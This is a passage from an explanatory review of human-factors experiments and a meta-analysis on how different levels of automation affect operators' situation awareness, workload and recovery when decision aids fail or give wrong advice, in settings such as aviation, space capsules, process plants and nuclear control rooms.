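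But the fewest boxes got through at Rigid System and Automated Decision Making, and the latter used joint planning. A designer who cares mostly about overlooked tasks might therefore still use joint planning, though one who cares mostly about how much work gets done would avoid it.

### Recovery and awareness came apart

The students recovered better from failures when they had helped carry out the actions. After Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making, they took longer to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes once they had it. Batch Processing differs from Action Support only in who carries out the actions, so this looks like good evidence that carrying them out helps people to take over.

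Implementing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the computer also did all of it at levels 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and Kaber and Endsley don't single those out for poor recovery. They blame the fact that students lined up targets in advance under both Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making. Students who were thinking about the next few boxes could miss that the computer had just stopped. A pilot busy planning the approach to his new airport might miss a failure in the same way, even though we normally want pilots to think ahead.

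The awareness results are harder to reconcile with the 1995 experiment, in which people reportedly lost comprehension. In this study, the levels differed reliably only on comprehension, which meant knowing which targets mattered most and how far along they were. Comprehension was better at the four levels where the computer made or shared the selection (6, 8, 9 and 10) than at any other level, including Manual Control.

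At the Automated Decision Making level, students had some of the best comprehension but some of the worst recoveries, so understanding the situation was evidently not enough for them to take over quickly.

Kaber and Endsley attribute the better comprehension to the lighter workload. Students who had to monitor, plan and select may have had too little time left to take in the targets. This is plausible, but a lack of time should have harmed perception as well, and the study found no reliable difference in perception. With so few trials per level, it could easily have missed one.

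Workload might still explain why the two experiments disagree. Someone clearing targets makes one choice after another, and each choice takes time away from looking at the rest of the screen. A pilot picking a new route makes one big choice and has several minutes to study it. If the system made these choices, the person clearing targets could have more time to look around, while the pilot could no longer have a reason to look.

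The target experiment also counts against an idea suggested by the Moon and robot studies, that automation harms awareness mainly when it takes over the task people needed the information for. Students needed to know the priorities to select targets, yet they knew them better when the computer made or shared the selections. Perhaps they could work out the priorities by watching which boxes it chose. Users can learn much less from an expert system that shows a single route.

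A follow-up, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, used five of the ten levels and had 30 people monitor a gauge alongside the main task. The automation switched on and off during the task, and the share of time it was on ranged from none to all. The level of automation substantially affected awareness and main-task performance but had little effect on workload. The share of time the automation was on mattered more for workload and for how well people monitored the gauge. So handing control back to people every few minutes may change their workload without improving their awareness much.

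### Is it the same "intermediate"?

Here is a rough translation of Endsley's three middle levels into the four functions:

| Level in the five-level scale | Generating | Selecting | Implementing | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Both | Person | Person | Shared Control |
| Consensual | Computer | Computer, if the person agrees | Computer | Blended Decision Making |
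| Monitored | Computer | Computer, unless the person objects | Computer | Supervisory Control |

None of the levels matches exactly, and decision support is the worst match. On the ten-level scale, the person implements alone only under Manual Control, so no level has the computer suggest and the person both choose and carry out the choice. At the level called Decision Support, the computer carries out the choice. Since recovery depended partly on who did the implementing, people might recover well with decision support in Endsley's original sense but badly with the later version.

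The table of functions also omits the difference between agreeing and failing to object, which determines what happens when the operator is distracted.

The 1995 experiment itself gives a reason not to treat the middle levels as equivalent. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, reports that operators with the consensual expert system lost the most on returning to manual work in that experiment. Those operators had to agree before the system acted, so they nominally had more control than people at the monitored level or under full automation. If each increase in control gave extra protection, they should not have lost the most.

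### Three aids for a space capsule

Manzey's team tested a similar distinction with 56 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system. The system kept a space capsule's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an alarm went off. The student had to find the cause and order the right repair, which took a minute, while keeping the capsule stable. Students also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

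There were 14 students in each group:

- Manual: no aid.
- Diagnosis: the aid named the fault, and the student did the rest.
- Recommended actions: the aid named the fault and listed what to do, and the student did it.
- Action after consent: the aid also carried out the whole list if the student confirmed.

The last two are close to decision support and the consensual level on Endsley's five-level scale.

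After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked manually in the first block. The three groups with aids used them in the next three blocks and lost them in the fifth. This design is better than comparing groups only after a failure, because it shows how well each student managed before having any help.

While the aids were working, students who had one diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91 percent in the manual group. Students whose aid acted after they consented needed about 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with about 28 seconds for students with the other two aids. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so students must have accepted it faster when the aid was going to act on it. They also did fewer of the checks that involved adjusting the system to see what happened.

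In the last block, the three groups that had lost their aids diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start. They were also faster, and diagnosis time is this experiment's closest measure to the decision time that Endsley and Kiris recorded. The kind of aid made no reliable difference to either result.

Between the first block and the last, students who had used the first two aids became considerably better at keeping the oxygen level within limits during a fault, while those whose aid had acted for them became slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak, and the difference was statistically significant when they combined the first two groups.

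Lack of practice seems the simplest explanation. The students in the action-after-consent group had not stabilised the capsule by hand for two hours, and they fell behind at that task. They had kept reading about faults, and their diagnosis did not suffer. The first experiment didn't test their situation awareness, so it can't show whether that also declined.

### When the aid was wrong

Near the end of the fourth block, a seventh fault occurred, and the aid misdiagnosed it. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it.

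| Group | Got the seventh fault wrong |
|---|---|
| Manual | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Action after consent | 5 of 14 |

Across the three aids, 18 of 42 students went wrong, compared with one of the 14 who had no aid. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap this large about 2 percent of the time. The differences between the aids were tiny. Leaving the planning and action to the students did not noticeably protect them from a bad diagnosis, perhaps because the mistake arose at a step that all three aids automated.

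Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey's team suspected that the 11 had looked at the numbers without taking them in. That resembles the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris proposed, and it suggests that making operators open the right displays may not fix the problem.

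In a second experiment with 88 students, researchers froze the simulation just after the students had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. The results suggested that students could accept a wrong diagnosis because they skipped some of the checks, saw the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway, or looked at the evidence inattentively. A single failure of the aid also affected students more strongly than a run of correct advice did.

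Other experiments have found that bad advice does more damage at higher levels. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots made worse decisions with either aid than with none, and the aid that recommended actions did more harm. Many pilots followed the aid even though physical cues contradicted it.

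An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues complicates the case for keeping people involved. Using essentially the same space capsule, they compared an aid that recommended actions with one that acted unless the operator vetoed it. After a complete failure, the people who had only a veto did better, and they had spent more time checking the diagnoses. Manzey's team cautions that practice strongly affected the results and that the veto aid always waited for a fixed interval, which gave people time to check. With an aid that waits for consent, people can save time by pressing the button at once. The fixed wait might therefore explain why the veto aid did well, in which case designers could add one at other levels too.

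### A chemical plant with four levels of help

Idaho National Laboratory, which studies nuclear energy for the US government, ran two experiments on whether intermediate automation would suit new kinds of reactor. Reactor operators were hard to recruit, so Le Blanc and colleagues invented a chemical plant that undergraduates could learn to run. The plant heated water, mixed it with a made-up chemical and supplied the mixture to two customers. An operator had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits.

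The intermediate level shows again how loosely the names are used. The researchers say they modelled it on Decision Support from the ten-level scale, in which the computer offers a list of options. But their screen showed one solution at a time, which the system carried out if the operator confirmed it. Operators could also disregard the solution, and could still make adjustments by hand. This is much closer to Endsley's consensual level, and Le Blanc's team also classes it as "operation by consent" on a scale designed for nuclear plants.

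They compared this with manual control, full automation and "adaptable automation", in which the operator chose which parts of the plant to automate and could take back control of them.

In the first experiment, 101 psychology students each spent about an hour on the task. Awareness did not differ between the levels, and intermediate automation did no better or worse than adaptable automation. These results deserve little weight because the students had little training, manual control required many actions a minute, and many students lost control of the plant and never regained it. People in that position may have poor awareness at any level of automation. Students also delegated a similar number of actions at the intermediate and adaptable levels, so the two may have been much the same in practice.

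The second experiment was more careful. Sixteen laboratory staff, four of whom had worked as process operators, spent ten hours on it and used all four levels. Before starting, they had to run the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. Using staff is unusual in this field. Jamieson and Skraaning note that only four of the 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis included anyone other than students.

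In each 20-minute session, a customer changed an order twice, and a pump or its automation failed twice. The researchers recorded how long any part of the plant was outside its limits during the minute before or after each event.

| Average seconds out of limits in one minute | Manual | Intermediate | Adaptable | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a changed order | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
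| After production restarted | 8.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| After a fault | 5.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 16.7 |

Full automation helped most in normal running but left people worst off after a fault. Intermediate automation kept about nine-tenths of manual control's advantage over full automation after a fault. After a changed order, it saved only 1.3 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for full automation. It did better during steady running.

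This is the clearest result in favour of an intermediate level, but it doesn't necessarily mean that involvement kept people alert. When a pump failed in automatic mode, the operator had to switch it to manual before adjusting the flow. Someone already running the pump by hand could skip that step. The intermediate level also warned operators when something was about to go out of limits and estimated how long they had. If those warnings continued during faults, they could have helped people who weren't paying much attention.

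The faults were also frequent, and people got better at handling them. The average time out of limits after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of trials to 8.1 seconds on the fourth. An operator who has seen two faults in the last 20 minutes is probably watching for a third, so these trials are a poor model of a system that fails once in several years.

Le Blanc's team concluded that more automation led to poorer awareness, but their figures hardly support this. They froze the simulation and asked participants what had happened in the last three minutes. Average scores out of 6 were 5.81 under manual control, 5.74 at both middle levels and 5.73 under full automation. When participants were asked which readings were out of limits, scores were lowest under manual control, at 6.83 out of 7 against about 6.95 for the rest. That difference may only reflect harder questions, since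 "nothing" is an easy answer when the plant is running smoothly. With scores this close to perfect, the questions couldn't have detected much loss of awareness.

Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) write in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, the project's later design guidance, that higher levels of automation improve performance for many functions but worsen it for some, including decision-making. The four-level experiment couldn't test this distinction. The claim about decision-making doesn't quite fit the target experiment, where automating selection slightly improved performance. They also suggest that a good display can offset some of the harm from high automation, which would let a designer keep the automation and improve the display.

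The table below compares these experiments with the one from 1995. "Intermediate" means something different in almost every row.

| Study | Intermediate level used | Effect on awareness | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | Expert system at several levels, including consensual | Lower with automation; the loss depended on the level of control | Slower decisions; the consensual group lost the most |
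| Kaber and Endsley | Levels 2 to 9 of the ten-level scale | Better comprehension at levels 6, 8 and 9, and also under full automation | Worse after levels 3 and 8 |
| *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, first experiment | Diagnosis only; recommended actions; action after consent | Not measured | Diagnosis unharmed; weak evidence of poorer manual control after the consent aid |
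| Le Blanc and colleagues, first experiment | One proposed solution, carried out after consent | No difference between levels | No advantage for either intermediate or adaptable automation over the other |
| Le Blanc and colleagues, second experiment | The same | Scores near the maximum at every level | Nearly as good as manual control and much better than full automation |

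## What do pooled results and studies of complex work show?

Many of these experiments were too small to be conclusive alone, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 in a meta-analysis. Participants with more automation tended to perform better while it worked, but to have poorer awareness and recover less well after it failed. These drawbacks were modest on average, but only half of the experiments had measured recovery, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the pattern applies to trained people doing realistic work.

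### Ranking the automation

An experiment qualified for the meta-analysis if it compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation than another if it automates later stages of the work or does more of the same stage. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

In the invented diversion, a program that displays the weather gathers information. If it also works out which routes the fuel will cover, it analyses information. Recommending "north" is part of the third stage, selecting an action. Entering the route carries out that action. Decision support therefore automates part of the third stage, although the pilot makes the final choice.

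Onnasch's team gave manual control a rank of 0 in each experiment and numbered the other conditions upwards from 1. The ranks show only the order, so the step from 1 to 2 could be much bigger than the step from 2 to 3. They also don't show whether a program that does a lot of analysis automates more than one that does a little selecting, but none of the 18 experiments compared the two.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, expected that the more a system does, the more it helps when it works and the worse people cope when it fails. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

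### Turning results into rank correlations

The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so Onnasch's team also ranked the conditions by their results, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. It then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, which is +1 if the more automated condition did better in every pair and −1 if it did worse in every pair.

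The space capsule experiment by Manzey's team makes a good example. Students who had used the diagnosis aid or the recommended-actions aid became better at controlling the oxygen level by hand, while those whose aid had acted after they consented became slightly worse. If we treat the first two groups as tied, the three pairs look like this:

| Less automated aid | More automated aid | Which group recovered better? | Order |
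|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Recommended actions | Neither | Tied |
| Diagnosis | Action after consent | Diagnosis | Opposite |
| Recommended actions | Action after consent | Recommended actions | Opposite |

The formula is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on recovery)

All three pairs differ in automation, and two also differ in recovery. Those two are in the opposite order and none are in the same order, so tau is (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2), or −0.82. The meta-analysis lists the same value for this experiment, although other rankings could also produce it.

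Onnasch's team averaged these values across experiments, which let them combine reaction times, error counts and questionnaire scores. But with this method, a one-second delay counts as much as a one-minute delay if both are statistically significant, and a study of 20 people counts as much as a study of 200. Small experiments are also likely to miss real differences, and the method records these as ties.

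### What the averages show

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | More automation went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better performance in 12, worse in 1 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower workload in 6, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Poorer awareness in 5, better in 2 |
| Recovery after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Poorer recovery in 5, clearly better in 1 |

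The benefit while the automation worked is by far the best supported result. Chance alone would produce an average worsening in recovery this large about 3 percent of the time, and an average loss of awareness this large about 5 percent of the time. These figures come from one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double them.

The evidence on workload is weaker than reported. Onnasch's team gave a p value of about 0.05, but their t value of 1.28 across 12 experiments corresponds to about 0.11.

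The pooled measure of awareness includes tests of what people knew, but Onnasch's team also counted mistakes such as following wrong advice as signs of lost awareness. By that standard, the pilot who accepted the poor eastern route to San Antonio lacked awareness, although he could explain in the debriefing why he would prefer the western one.

The 1995 navigation experiment is one of the 18, so the meta-analysis does not independently confirm its result. Its tau is −0.84 for both awareness and recovery, among the most strongly negative in the pool. Without it, the average would weaken to −0.27 for recovery and −0.24 for awareness. By the same one-tailed test, chance would produce averages this large about 7 percent of the time for recovery and 10 percent for awareness. Dropping one of the other strongly negative experiments would have much the same effect, so the averages depend heavily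 on a few results.

Across five levels, the value of −0.84 arises only if three levels tie and every other pair falls in the expected order. Manual control could have come first, followed by the three intermediate levels together and then full automation. But decision support and the consensual level could instead have tied with manual control, so the value doesn't show whether decision support was as good as working without help. Neither ordering fits well with the report by Manzey's team that the consensual group lost the most. The meta-analysis counted only significant differences, though, so that group's larger loss could have counted as a tie.

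Awareness was better with more automation in two experiments, one of which was Endsley and Kaber's with the moving targets. The pool has little else about choosing routes, but it includes Calhoun's experiment on rerouting uncrewed aircraft, the only one in which performance was worse with more automation even in routine work.

Onnasch's team concluded that every increase in automation seems to bring some risk of poorer recovery. They therefore doubted the simple rule people often take from the 1995 experiment, that a medium degree of automation is best.

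### Does a recommendation cross a critical boundary?

Onnasch's team also proposed that the harms of automation rise sharply once a system moves from analysing information to helping select an action. If they are right, a navigation aid could safely show which routes the fuel will cover, but decision support that recommended one would do harm, even though the person still chooses. The team suggested that people stay better informed when they choose for themselves, because of the generation effect.

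They based this on six experiments that had conditions on both sides of the boundary. The average tau for recovery was −0.90 in these experiments, compared with −0.34 in the whole pool. However, the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, both run by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch.

One of the two was the space capsule experiment, where the decline came only with the aid that carried out the actions, one step later than the proposed boundary. The 1995 experiment can't help locate that boundary, because even its lowest level of automation gave recommendations.

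The evidence for the boundary is stronger when the aid gives bad advice. Zhang's pilots chose the overcrowded airport much more often when the aid recommended it than when they had only a table of information. But those pilots still had their aid, so the result is little evidence of how they would have coped if it had stopped working. In the space capsule study, even an aid that gave only a diagnosis misled students, which suggests that a system can do harm without recommending an action.

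The team's practical advice was more cautious. It recommended that operators stay involved to some extent in both selecting and carrying out actions if recovery matters a lot. Decision support in Endsley's original sense meets that condition, although an operator can technically meet it by accepting every recommendation.

### Recovery in simulated air traffic control

A later experiment compared two systems on either side of the boundary. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students manage simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. The students had to spot pairs of aircraft that were going to come too close to each other and move one of them to a different altitude. Half of them used each system:

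- Lower degree: the program highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths. The student judged whether they would come too close and stepped in if necessary.
- Higher degree: the program resolved conflicts by itself, sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher and recording the change in a log.

Both programs handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. The student groups did not differ reliably in how many of the missed conflicts they caught, but when students caught one, those with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve it. This resembles the 1995 result, which also concerned decision time.

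Everyone had spent an hour judging conflicts by hand and then half an hour managing traffic manually, so a complete lack of experience can't explain the delay. But students with the highlighting system kept judging pairs throughout the experiment, so they stayed in practice and had a reason to keep looking.

The experiment compared highlighting, which left the whole choice to the student, with a system that chose and acted without asking. It shows that moving from highlighting to automatic action slowed recovery. Neither system was decision support, so the experiment does not show whether a system that suggested a new altitude and waited for the student would also have slowed recovery.

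Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether a person's state of mind could predict recovery. Every three minutes, they paused the task and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10. They then compared the ratings from before each failure with what the student did afterwards.

When a student's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who would normally catch 80 percent would then catch about 70 percent. Workload didn't predict response time across the two groups, but with the highlighting system, each extra point slowed students by nearly six seconds.

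Students did worse when they felt busier than usual, which points against the common theory that automation harms recovery by leaving people with too little to do. They also caught fewer problems as their fatigue rose.

The effects of trust were less consistent. Students caught more of the conflicts the automation missed when they trusted it more than usual, perhaps because they had learned when it was likely to fail. But in an earlier experiment by the same team, with 102 people and the higher degree of automation, rising trust slowed recovery. An operator's trust would therefore be a weak basis for deciding when a system should take back work or hand it over.

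The team did not test situation awareness, because doing so would have taken too long and interrupted the task. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the students who recovered slowly also knew less about the traffic.

### Do trained operators pay the same price?

Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined the four experiments in the meta-analysis that had tested people other than students. Calhoun's team tested military personnel, as did Cummings and Mitchell. Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots. The table shows each experiment's tau values, with a dash where the meta-analysis has none.

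| Experiment | Routine performance | Recovery | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | – | – |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the trade-off in complex work. They thought the meta-analysis might be useful for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but objected that it came without a warning against applying it more widely.

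That warning seems justified, because only one of the four experiments has a value for recovery. The case that experts avoid the drawback is much weaker, because a zero means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and the military personnel in Calhoun's experiment were new to their task.

The table also leaves out the most relevant result from Sarter and Schroeder's pilots, that wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended actions. The meta-analysis did not count this under recovery because the aid gave bad advice instead of breaking down. This result and Zhang's suggest that professional training doesn't reliably protect people from a poor recommendation. It is much less certain how well professionals cope when they lose the aid altogether.

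Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether levels of automation are useful for design. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that found several airlines had abandoned the rigid definitions of levels they started with. Pilots could switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer in different combinations, and these did not form a single scale. A pilot might choose the route by hand while the autopilot flies it, and someone told only that this arrangement is "intermediate" would learn little about what the pilot is likely to know.

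### The nuclear control room experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts came partly from their own simulator experiments, which began in 1997 and which they discuss in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the lumberjack effect directly by analysing an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

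Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the automation never failed. The crews used a computer system to test the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. The "failure" was a valve that did not close, and the computer system could still help the crew deal with it.

In the invented diversion, this is like the military closing the northern airspace while the expert system keeps working. The pilot has a new problem but still has the aid, and more automation could easily help. The 1995 experiment instead tested what happens when the expert system itself stops. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier paper gives this objection some support. For what appears to be the same experiment, its table lists a result under routine performance but leaves the recovery column empty.

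The critics also objected to how the researchers measured awareness. The crews had to judge which readings were most important in a given situation, which partly tests general knowledge of the plant. A pilot might know that fuel is the most important thing to check before taking the direct route without knowing how much is left. SAGAT would test whether the pilot knew the amount. The increase in awareness was large, so automation may well have helped crews focus on the right things, but the result doesn't show that they knew the current readings better.

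The remaining objections are weaker. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the lumberjack effect, but a finding about recovery would still have mattered. Each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect worse performance during failures. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Wickens's team thought this deserved more attention. Operators may notice such problems before researchers can measure them, but people can also misjudge what they know, as the walkers in Zurich did.

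Even without these problems, the experiment would provide little evidence about decision support for routes. The automation helps the crew follow a test procedure that already sets out what to do, whereas a pilot who has to divert must choose between routes whose risks are uncertain.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the five points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), said that the critics had misrepresented their work, and kept their sceptical conclusion. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they used three aviation safety events to argue that researchers can define failure too narrowly. This is a fair point about safety. At Cali, the flight management computer followed the crew's instructions, so an experiment that only switched the computer off would miss the kind of confusion that led to the crash. But even under a broader definition, the nuclear experiment did not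 test recovery after an aid stops working.

Endsley also rejected their case against the lumberjack effect. She argued that the nuclear experiment had methodological limitations and that their reasoning had conceptual errors. She thought their account of automation failure did not clearly set out the many barriers that can stop a failure from becoming an accident.

Other people can be one of those barriers. Cooke argued in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* that researchers should study how a whole system of people and machines responds to a failure. If the captain doesn't notice that the recommended route would leave the aircraft short of fuel, the first officer might. Most of the laboratory experiments tested one person at a time, so they could overstate the danger in a two-person cockpit, or understate it if each pilot assumes that the other has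 checked.

The two sides disagree less about whether the level of automation is enough to guide a design. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises 2018 papers in which Endsley treated the level of automation as one factor alongside the interface and the way people interact with the system, and Wickens called for changes to the existing models. In slides for NASA, Wickens said a transparent system could reduce the problems caused by high automation. The meta-analysis had looked for such a benefit from better displays and found none, but with so few experiments, Onnasch's team was reluctant to conclude that displays don't matter.
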